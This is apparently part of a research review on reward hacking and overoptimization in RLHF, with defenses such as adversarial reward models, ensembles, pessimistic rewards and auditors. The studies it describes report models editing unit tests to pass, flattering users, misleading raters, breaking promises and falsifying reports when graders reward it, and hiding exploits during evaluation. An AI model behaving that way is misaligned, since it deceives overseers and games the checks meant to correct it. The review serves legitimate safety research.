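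However, a language model that starts out fluent can still become incoherent during training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, using its own 0-to-9 ratings of its answers as the reward. The 60 training runs started from the same model but ended very differently. One produced hyphenated word salad, and another produced an answer that included the phrase "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10".

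Zhong describes the work as a toy project. Its runs show that a model can lose fluency within a few hundred training steps. The model being trained was also the judge, so its ratings could change along with its answers, and the runs don't show how often training against a frozen judge would make a policy produce nonsense.

A language model starts out writing fluent text, and this difference weakens the comparison with fooling images more than its lack of the judge's gradient does. The model is therefore unlikely to produce the textual equivalent of static, at least while something keeps it near ordinary text.

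### One set of weights for every prompt

The search for a fooling image can adjust every pixel of a single input. Training a policy changes weights that the model uses on every prompt, so an exploit has to work on enough prompts for the updates to add up. It also has to appear in the policy's own responses before training can reinforce it.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviors the reward function evaluates. Each of Zhong's runs used 2,400 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, or 38,400 responses. In a run of that size, an exploit that occurs once per 10,000 responses would appear about four times, while one that occurs once per million would have only about a 4% chance of appearing at all.

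Training can still reach rare behavior in stages. In the experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, answers grew much longer during training against a frozen discriminator. Slightly longer answers already scored better, and reinforcing them made still longer ones more likely, so the policy didn't have to produce very long answers at the start.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of selection with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If an update multiplies the probability of each response x by w(x), then in its simplest form

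change in a trait's frequency = covariance of w and the trait

Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user, and an update makes those responses 20% more likely. The share of flattering responses rises to 12%, and this 2-point increase is the covariance. If no response flatters the user, the covariance is zero and flattery can't spread, even if the judge would have scored it highly.

A small simulated policy trained with GRPO illustrates this. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but a separate trait was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. When no action displayed the trait, its frequency did not change.

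A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, which has no parallel in a search over one picture. This helps explain how a habit such as OpenAI's goblins could appear in conversations where nobody was rewarding it. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, which protects it from most of the judge's peculiar errors, because an error that depends on the exact wording of one prompt is hard to reuse. But an exploit that does generalize can affect millions of answers, while a fooling image is only one bad picture.

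### Errors that people share with the judge

People can easily catch a fooling image because they can see that static is not a lion. A language model's padding, flattery and confident mistakes are harder to catch because people often approve of them. A reward model that scores flattery highly may be predicting its raters' choices correctly. In that case, the error is that raters' choices differ from what they would prefer on reflection, and collecting more of the same ratings won't fix it.

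Flattery is the best-documented case. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found, in human preference data collected by Anthropic, that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against models of those preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

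In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked people to judge outputs for 250 problems per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

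For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one was trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compare chat models on that website. The specialized one was trained on people's judgments of answers to this type of question. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

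| Reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

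Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests raters tended to write but failed on other inputs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that the code cut the passages short before giving them to the policy. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, the policy learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

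They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or test the specialized reward model.

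Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check everything. This is a fair description of the raters, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. It is a weaker defense of the policy's training, because a model that can't see the evidence has no way to earn reward by being right. The question-answering results therefore show what happens when a model can raise its score only by being more persuasive. They are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where being right usually helps.

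The programming result also has flaws, though fewer. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they dispute the size of the effect and the claim that it arose from standard training.

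Fooling images are too reassuring as a model of reward hacking because a reward model can share errors with human raters. In the image experiments, a person could always check the result, but raters may approve a policy's most successful exploits.

### Policies that represent their graders

Unlike a picture, which contains no information about the classifier that will score it, a language model can have beliefs about its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

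Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behavior, because a grader usually rewards what the developers want. A model that cares about the task and one that follows the grader would then give the same answers. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't solve the problem, since it may recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead:

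1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might favor double quotation marks in code while users favor single ones.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did what it had learned that the grader preferred.

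The documents describe preferences but never show an AI following them, so the model can't copy the behavior from them. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four coding evaluations.

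Højmark and colleagues then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how strongly the models sided with one over the other changed much less.

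A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | After learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | After learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

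In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences. The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate without having read any of the documents. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

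The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo is not a reward seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the procedure many times before it worked reliably, so they warn that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

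Reward-seeking could plausibly grow with training because it succeeds in many environments, while some habits succeed in only one. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeded by 1.01, and reward-seeking starts out a millionth as common as a habit that works in only one environment. After 2,000 steps in that environment, reward-seeking is still a millionth as common, since both have grown equally. But if the 2,000 steps are split evenly among ten environments, each with its own habit, every habit grows for only 200 steps while reward-seeking grows for all 2,000. Reward-seeking then ends up about 60 times as common as any one habit.

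The blog post *Physics of RL* explores a mathematical toy model of this idea, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments that are still mostly qualitative.

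The argument from variety depends on reward-seeking carrying over from one environment to others, and the invented example assumes that it does. Training may also favor something other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that would score well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

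Of all the differences, reward-seeking changes the form of the problem the most. A fooling image exploits errors in particular judges, and a new judge often labels it differently. A reward-seeking policy can adjust when it learns that the grader has changed. During training, it still does harm only if the grader is faulty, because following a correct grader produces correct answers. But it may stop behaving well once it believes that nobody is grading it.

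### Rewards that come from tests

Many rewards today come from automatic tests, or from language models that check a response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In 2026, the AI safety organization Redwood Research trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues report that the reward depended on whether a solution passed the unit tests, and that nothing in the training checked how the model made them pass. Both models learned to hack the reward by editing the test files instead of solving the problems.

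Parts of the fooling-image account fit this case well. The tests were a proxy for working code, and training raised the proxy score without producing working code. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure is mainly causal. Good code makes tests pass, but rewriting the tests so that they pass does not improve the code. The reward also failed to account for whether the tests were still the original ones.

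The explanation based on learned judges does not apply when a language model edits the unit tests it is scored on. A unit test has no trained weights and no large region of unfamiliar inputs to which it gives high scores. The edited tests reported their own results correctly. An image search would be comparable only if it could rewrite the classifier. The remedy is also simpler than any known remedy for fooling images, because developers can stop a model from editing the test files, although it may then find another flaw to exploit.

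Beliefs about graders also influenced the two hacking models more than the original models. In a test with a choice between two ways of writing loops, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. None of the fictional documents mentioned editing tests, so training on this one trick seems to have strengthened a broader tendency, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

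Researchers built these models to study reward hacking, so the results show that it can happen but not how often. Reward hacking also occurs in models meant for release. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

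Rubric-based graders are closer to the image case because they are learned judges. Breaking a verdict into specific criteria may reduce the influence of a vague impression of quality, but the model that checks the criteria can still make mistakes. A response that includes a statement that it deserves full marks, like the one in Zhong's experiment, could plausibly exploit those mistakes.

Tests and rubrics therefore change how a policy exploits its reward. They support the general lesson about proxies, but when the reward is a plain test, fooling images are little help in predicting where its gaps will be.

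### Are best-of-n experiments a fair test?

Some of the evidence for overoptimization in language models comes from best-of-n selection against a weak reward model. One can object that these experiments don't resemble realistic problems, because picking from a batch doesn't reproduce training and because developers would normally use a stronger judge.

The point about training is partly right. Best-of-n can reveal a judge's errors, but an exploit it finds on one prompt doesn't become more likely on the next. If an exploit appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses, choosing from 1,000 responses would include it on only about 10% of prompts. A training run that sampled it a few times and rewarded it could eventually make the model produce it on nearly all of them. Best-of-n can therefore understate the danger from rare exploits that generalize. It can also overstate the danger from errors that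 depend on the details of one prompt, because it can select them but a trained model could not easily reuse them.

Even so, Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reinforcement learning as with best-of-n. Best-of-n is much less useful for predicting when the fall will begin under reinforcement learning, because the two methods peak at very different KL divergences.

The reruns by Chandna and colleagues partly support the complaint about weak judges. Accuracy rose substantially only when the policy and the reward model could both read the full passage, so an experiment with a badly handicapped judge may understate how much training can help. But the handicap alone did not produce reward hacking, because the hacking was already gone when the newer model trained with the passages still cut. Reinforcement learning, the more realistic search used in these runs, did not make up for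 the missing information.

A stronger judge doesn't always help. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, policies were usually worse when trained with judges that agreed more often with the gold standard. The weak-judge scenario may also become more realistic as policies improve, because people and reward models will have to assess work they could not have done themselves, as a rater with limited time to check a long program already does.

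## Would adversarially robust reward models and judges prevent overoptimization?

Experiments show that robust reward models can delay or reduce overoptimization, but not that they prevent it. In four recent tests, language models trained against robust reward models gave better answers than those trained against ordinary ones, or could train for longer before their answers got worse. None of the tests applied enough optimization to show whether the robust reward models would eventually fail too. Researchers have tested defenses for superhuman Go programs more severely, by training new attackers against each one, and the attackers beat every defense.

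### The case for robust judges

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that most plans for making AI safe depend on judges that can withstand attack. It divides the models used in training into a main system, which developers plan to deploy, and helpers, which they use to train or check it. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is a helper. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward model's score, including responses that exploit its errors, so the policy in effect attacks the reward model even if it has no goals of its own.

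The essay rates five kinds of scheme by how able the main system is to exploit its helper and how much incentive it has to do so. The ratings are subjective:

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
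| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. It is as vulnerable to overoptimization as ordinary RLHF because the main system is still trained on the helper's judgments. A model that only imitates human examples isn't rewarded for misleading a helper, but its performance levels off at about that of humans. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit by letting an imitation model consult copies of itself and then training a new model to imitate the result. The copies are in a good position to exploit each other's weaknesses, but training doesn't reward them for doing so.

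Auditing tools inspect a model without training it. The risk of overoptimization rises if developers change the training and try again whenever a model fails an audit, because the audit then becomes another score to optimize.

As evidence that helpers will be exploitable, the essay says that no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task had, to its authors' knowledge, withstood a well-resourced attack. It gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, 45% that they will do so afterwards and 35% that they never will. The problem counts as solved if attackers can't practically cause a catastrophe, even if they can still cause limited losses.

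The argument is strongest for a frozen judge. The essay accepts that people can correct a reward model during training if the exploit doesn't also fool them and their corrections arrive in time. A judge that developers keep updating, like the discriminator in a GAN, mainly has to score the policy's current outputs correctly. But human feedback is slow, so developers usually want to optimize for a long time between corrections, which requires the judge to be right about a much wider range of outputs.

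### Ensembles of reward models

An early defense was to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both tested this in 2023, and Eisenstein et al. found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 5, 5 and 5, and a padded answer 9, 9 and 0. Averaging the scores favors the padded answer, 6 to 5. A more cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation from the average. This lowers the padded answer's score by about 4.2, to 1.8, and leaves the honest answer's at 5, so the honest answer wins. But if all three models give the padded answer a 9, it wins under either rule. Reward models trained on the same preferences can easily share an error, as image classifiers trained on the same photographs do.

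Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found another weakness by measuring how well disagreement between two reward models predicted a gold reward model's score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses written to make the two models disagree. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning about strange responses, but penalizing it throughout training mostly adds noise while the responses are still ordinary.

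In a later comparison of several defenses on Llama-3.1-8B, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found a partial benefit from an averaged ensemble. Ordinary reward training raised the model's rate of sycophancy, or giving in to a user who disagrees with a correct answer, from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the ensemble, the rate rose to 49.8%. The ensemble therefore prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy, but only about 30% of the increase in programs that cheated on their tests.

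### Training on adversarial responses

Bukharin and colleagues turned the disagreement between reward models into a method of attack. Their procedure, Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Train a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep the responses that beat the starting model's average score on the target and cause unusually large disagreement.
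3. Pair each one with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch, then attack it in the same way.

The attacking policy's reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ is around 10. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 10, a good response that scores 1 on both models gets a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while nonsense that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets 1 + 20 = 21. If the target's score falls below the threshold, the attacker gets a large penalty.

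The attack worked on three of the best public reward models of the time. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third, with 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation. These responses resemble fooling images. Four people who didn't know which method had produced each response agreed that the high-scoring one was worse in 79% to 100% of cases. When the researchers instead trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal time, its responses were judged worse in the same test only 18–24% of the time. Ordinary overoptimization thus produced much milder failures than the deliberate attack.

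To test the defense, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and used them to train policies of the same size. With real preference data and the ordinary reward model, policy quality peaked after about 80 steps. With the hardened reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with the ordinary one. In the simulated version of the experiment, the hardened model raised peak quality only slightly, so it mostly helped by delaying the decline.

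After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. The retrained models resist this kind of attack, but the researchers didn't test them against a new method. The attack also can't find responses that both reward models overrate. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse, probably because the pairs were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

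Using language models and another reward model to judge the trained policies is a serious weakness. In the attacks on a 70-billion-parameter reward model, people judged the high-scoring response worse 83% of the time, but the language model Llama 405B did so only 24% of the time. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for Llama, which had to give the same verdict with the responses in either order. The responses may also have fooled Llama in the same way they fooled the reward model.

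In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used several simpler attacks instead of one trained attacker. Their combined method penalized a reward model during training if its score rose after random misspellings, word swaps or an inserted unrelated sentence. It also trained the model to keep its preferences under small changes to the numbers that represent each word. They then attacked the trained reward models by repeatedly editing rejected answers, testing 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps. For inserted sentences, they counted an attack as successful if it raised a good answer's score at all.

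| Attack | Success against ordinary reward model | Success against hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The hardened model was still easy to fool with enough attempts, although plausible swaps needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues warn that testing with too few attempts can make a model look much more robust than it is, as it would have here. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Larger models weren't reliably more robust either, and in a family of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

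They also used the hardened reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B for one pass through the prompts, or about 640 steps. Gemini 3 Flash compared the results. These are the figures for the medium-strength version of the defense:

| Comparison | KL penalty 0.01 | KL penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened reward against original model | 57.5% wins, 38.4% losses | 55.4% wins, 37.4% losses |
| Ordinary reward against original model | 55.5% wins, 39.2% losses | 52.5% wins, 40.3% losses |
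| Hardened reward against ordinary reward | 46.3% wins, 42.6% losses | 46.1% wins, 39.9% losses |

The policies trained on hardened rewards also tended to stay closer to the original model, and the strongest defense kept them closest. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking. Staying closer can't by itself explain the better answers, because doubling the KL penalty with the ordinary reward made that policy do worse against the original model.

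That comparison also suggests that the ordinary reward hadn't yet been optimized past the point where the policy starts to get worse. The policy trained on it was still better than the original policy at the end, and the more loosely restrained version did better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hardening a reward model improves its guidance during a normal training run, but a weak test of what happens under strong optimization.

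### Pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to responses that the preference data don't clearly support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained one by repeatedly lowering the scores of whatever it currently liked best. Their method, PET, adjusts the reward model to minimize

(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + w × (error in predicting human preferences)

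The first part penalizes a reward model for scoring its top-rated responses far above ordinary ones. The second part, with weight w, keeps the model consistent with the recorded preferences. Without the second part, the model could satisfy the first by giving every response the same score. At each step, the researchers drew 64 responses per prompt and used the highest-scoring one to adjust the reward model.

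They tested the result by training 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. Qwen-2.5-32B compared the summaries with ones written by people. Before reward training, the 1-billion-parameter model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
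| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. This is the most encouraging of the four tests, because only the reward model kept the policy from producing nonsense. The pessimistic reward also remained useful much further from the starting policy than the searches used to train it had reached. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, although distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning aren't directly comparable.

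But the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2%. Pessimism replaced the penalty here without raising quality much. The table gives only one final result per run, so it doesn't show whether the 40.8% was still rising, had leveled off or had started to fall. The two unpenalized policies also didn't move equally far.

Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, selecting responses with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover. The proof assumes the correct reward is among the candidates the training can choose from. They also define the correct reward as the one that explains people's choices, so the guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes in those choices.

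### Auditing the reward during training

Beigi and colleagues left the reward model as it was and added a second network, the auditor, to detect exploits. First they trained a "hacker" policy to get high scores from the reward model without being flagged by the auditor, while the auditor learned to tell the hacker's responses from good ones. They then used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses when training the final policy:

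adjusted reward = reward × (auditor's confidence that the response is genuine)^γ

The auditor takes as input the numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score, which contain information that the score loses. In a test on high-scoring responses, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 would fall to 0.71 at the higher confidence and to 0.04 at the lower one.

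The researchers compared this method with other defenses on three known kinds of exploit. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Programs that cheated on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
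| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor prevented about 93% of the increase in sycophancy and 73% of the increase in cheating, with little loss of usefulness, but the model still cheated almost five times as often as before training. A benchmark measured sycophancy, and GPT-4 judged which programs had cheated. The paper reports about 72 hours of training on eight graphics processors but no number of steps, so it is hard to say how strong the optimization was.

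They argue that a policy can eventually find a way around a reward model that has been repaired once, whereas the auditor checks every response. But they also freeze the auditor before training the final policy. The policy's reward then depends on both networks, and a long enough search could find responses that fool both, as Borji's search fooled both a classifier and a detector. The auditor should last longer because it trained against a hacker trained to evade it, but this experiment doesn't show how much longer.

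The auditor also transferred poorly to some new exploits. One measure of its accuracy is how often it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, where guessing would score 50%. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 75–77%. Transfer between programming and either of these domains scored only 55–62%.

### Superhuman Go programs

A robust system should be easier to build for Go than for language. Go has two advantages that builders of reward models lack: the rules determine who won, so every finished game has a correct label, and the strongest programs play far better than people.

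*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo even when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. But the attacker lost to amateur human players, so it had found a weakness in KataGo without learning to play Go well.

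KataGo's main weakness involved a ring of connected stones. It did not detect the threat to its ring until it was too late, although people can easily learn to see it. Human experts copied this attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each defense.

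| Version of KataGo | Positions KataGo searched per move | Best new attacker's win rate at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

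KataGo is superhuman even when it searches only 64 positions per move, so all of these versions were much stronger than any person. The vision transformer also lost to attacks on rings, which suggests that the original network design wasn't the cause.

The defenses worked against the attacks used to train them. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker from the round before. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games by building a slightly different ring. The variations look almost the same to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

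The Go results make Bukharin and colleagues' two rounds of adversarial training look less reassuring. Their attack stopped working after the training, but the old attacks on KataGo also stopped working, and new ones still succeeded. The Go results also weaken the hope that people can correct each exploit as it appears, because thousands of correctly labeled examples of one exploit may not fix its close variants.

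The comparison has limits. A Go attacker can play any legal move, however strange, while a policy starts out writing ordinary text and often has a KL penalty that discourages it from moving far from that starting point. One blunder can lose a game of Go, but an error in a reward model must raise the reward on many prompts before it changes a policy much. The defenses also made attacks less reliable when KataGo searched more deeply. The results show that abundant correct labels and superhuman skill aren't enough for robustness, but they don't show that every reward model will fail as badly.

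### What would robustness mean for text?

Robust training for images relies on the assumption that a tiny change to every pixel leaves the correct label the same, which is usually true. Text has no equivalent rule, because adding the word "not" to a safety instruction can make it dangerous, while rewriting every sentence may leave the meaning unchanged.

Tamber and colleagues use rankings instead of measuring distance. A rejected answer should not outscore a better one after edits, and adding an unrelated sentence should not raise an answer's score. This approach works well for gibberish but less well for plausible edits, because several hundred such edits can improve an answer. In one of their examples, the rejected answer gives instructions for a program that generates racial slurs. After 195 word swaps, its final lines say that such content is illegal and can't be allowed. The edited answer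 is still bad because its first half is unchanged, but it may deserve some of the increase in its score.

Tseng and colleagues define robustness without distances in three ways, and each can be adapted to a judge of text:

- Human robustness: the Go program makes no losing blunders that a person would avoid. A judge would make no errors that a careful person would catch.
- Training-compute robustness: training a successful attacker takes a lot of computing. For a judge, this would be the cost of training a policy that exploits it.
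- Inference-compute robustness: the program can overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer. A judge would give better verdicts if it had more time to reason.

The last of these is uncertain for language models, since the reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiment usually trained worse policies.

All of these definitions require someone to know the right verdict. Adv-RM labels responses automatically by assuming that a response is bad if one reward model scores it highly and another scores it very low. People disagreed with that assumption or saw no difference in about a fifth of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model. Such errors matter little when the responses are mostly gibberish, but they would matter much more for persuasive wrong answers, which are the hardest to label and which a second reward model is likely to misjudge in the same way as the first.

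Even perfect agreement with human raters would leave a gap. A reward model's score can be written as

score = value on reflection + raters' error + model's error in predicting the raters

Adversarial training against human labels can reduce only the last term. Suppose an honest answer has a value of 5 and raters score it correctly, but they overrate a flattering answer with a value of 3 by 3 points. A reward model that predicts the raters perfectly scores the flattering answer 6 and the honest one 5. If the developers suspect the flattering answer is an exploit and ask the same raters to label it, the raters will confirm that it is better.

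Outside information can help. Beigi and colleagues checked the auditor's examples of good responses against measures specific to each task, such as whether an answer was correct, and this may be one reason the auditor reduced sycophancy so much. They acknowledge that problems in the preference data itself may need other remedies. Developers can check the raters on questions with known answers, but they often can't when the task is to write advice, plans or long research reports.

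### Delaying and preventing overoptimization

A robust reward model can delay the peak in quality without preventing the decline after it. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, quality peaked at about 55 nats, with a gold reward of 0.74. If hardening the reward model cut the error coefficient β by a fifth, the peak would move to about 245 nats and the gold reward there would rise to 1.25. Optimizing past that point would still lower the gold reward.

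Delaying overoptimization can be enough in practice, because developers eventually stop training. A delay is less useful if they can't tell when quality starts to fall, or if a much more capable policy needs far fewer steps to find an exploit. The number of training steps is also a poor measure of delay, because if the policy learns more slowly from a reward, the decline will come later even though the reward is no harder to exploit.

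A decisive test would freeze the hardened reward model and train several policies against it from scratch, without a KL penalty. Training would continue well past the point where an ordinary reward model fails, ideally at least ten times as far. Some of the policies should use search methods that were not used to harden the reward model, as Tseng and colleagues' new attackers did in Go.

People would need to judge the responses at many points during optimization, with enough time and tools to catch convincing mistakes. Researchers would check those human judgments using tasks whose answers they know but the judge can't see. They would mainly measure how high true quality rises, whether it later falls, and how much computing a policy needs to make it fall. If that took far more computing than any developer would use for training, the reward model would be safe enough for training, even if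 an exploit existed.

The test should also give the ordinary reward model the same budget. Adv-RM tripled the cost of training, and spending the extra money on more human preference data or a larger reward model might have delayed the decline just as much.

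## Is a learned model of human values like a face classifier or like a face generator?

A learned model of human values can be like either one, depending on how an AI uses it. An AI that mostly acts in ways typical of its good examples uses the model like a face generator, and generators now rarely draw a bad face. An AI that searches for whatever the model scores highest uses it like a face classifier, and may find the equivalent of a fooling image, something that scores highly but that people don't value. People who argued about the comparison were often asking different questions. Some asked whether a machine can learn what people value, and others asked whether it would act on what it had learned.

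### Hibbard's happiness recognizer

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted superintelligent machines to love people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed that simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic motive, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behavior and their unhappiness would discourage it. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard rejects constraining machines with laws, which he compares to the fixed, hand-written rules of an expert system.

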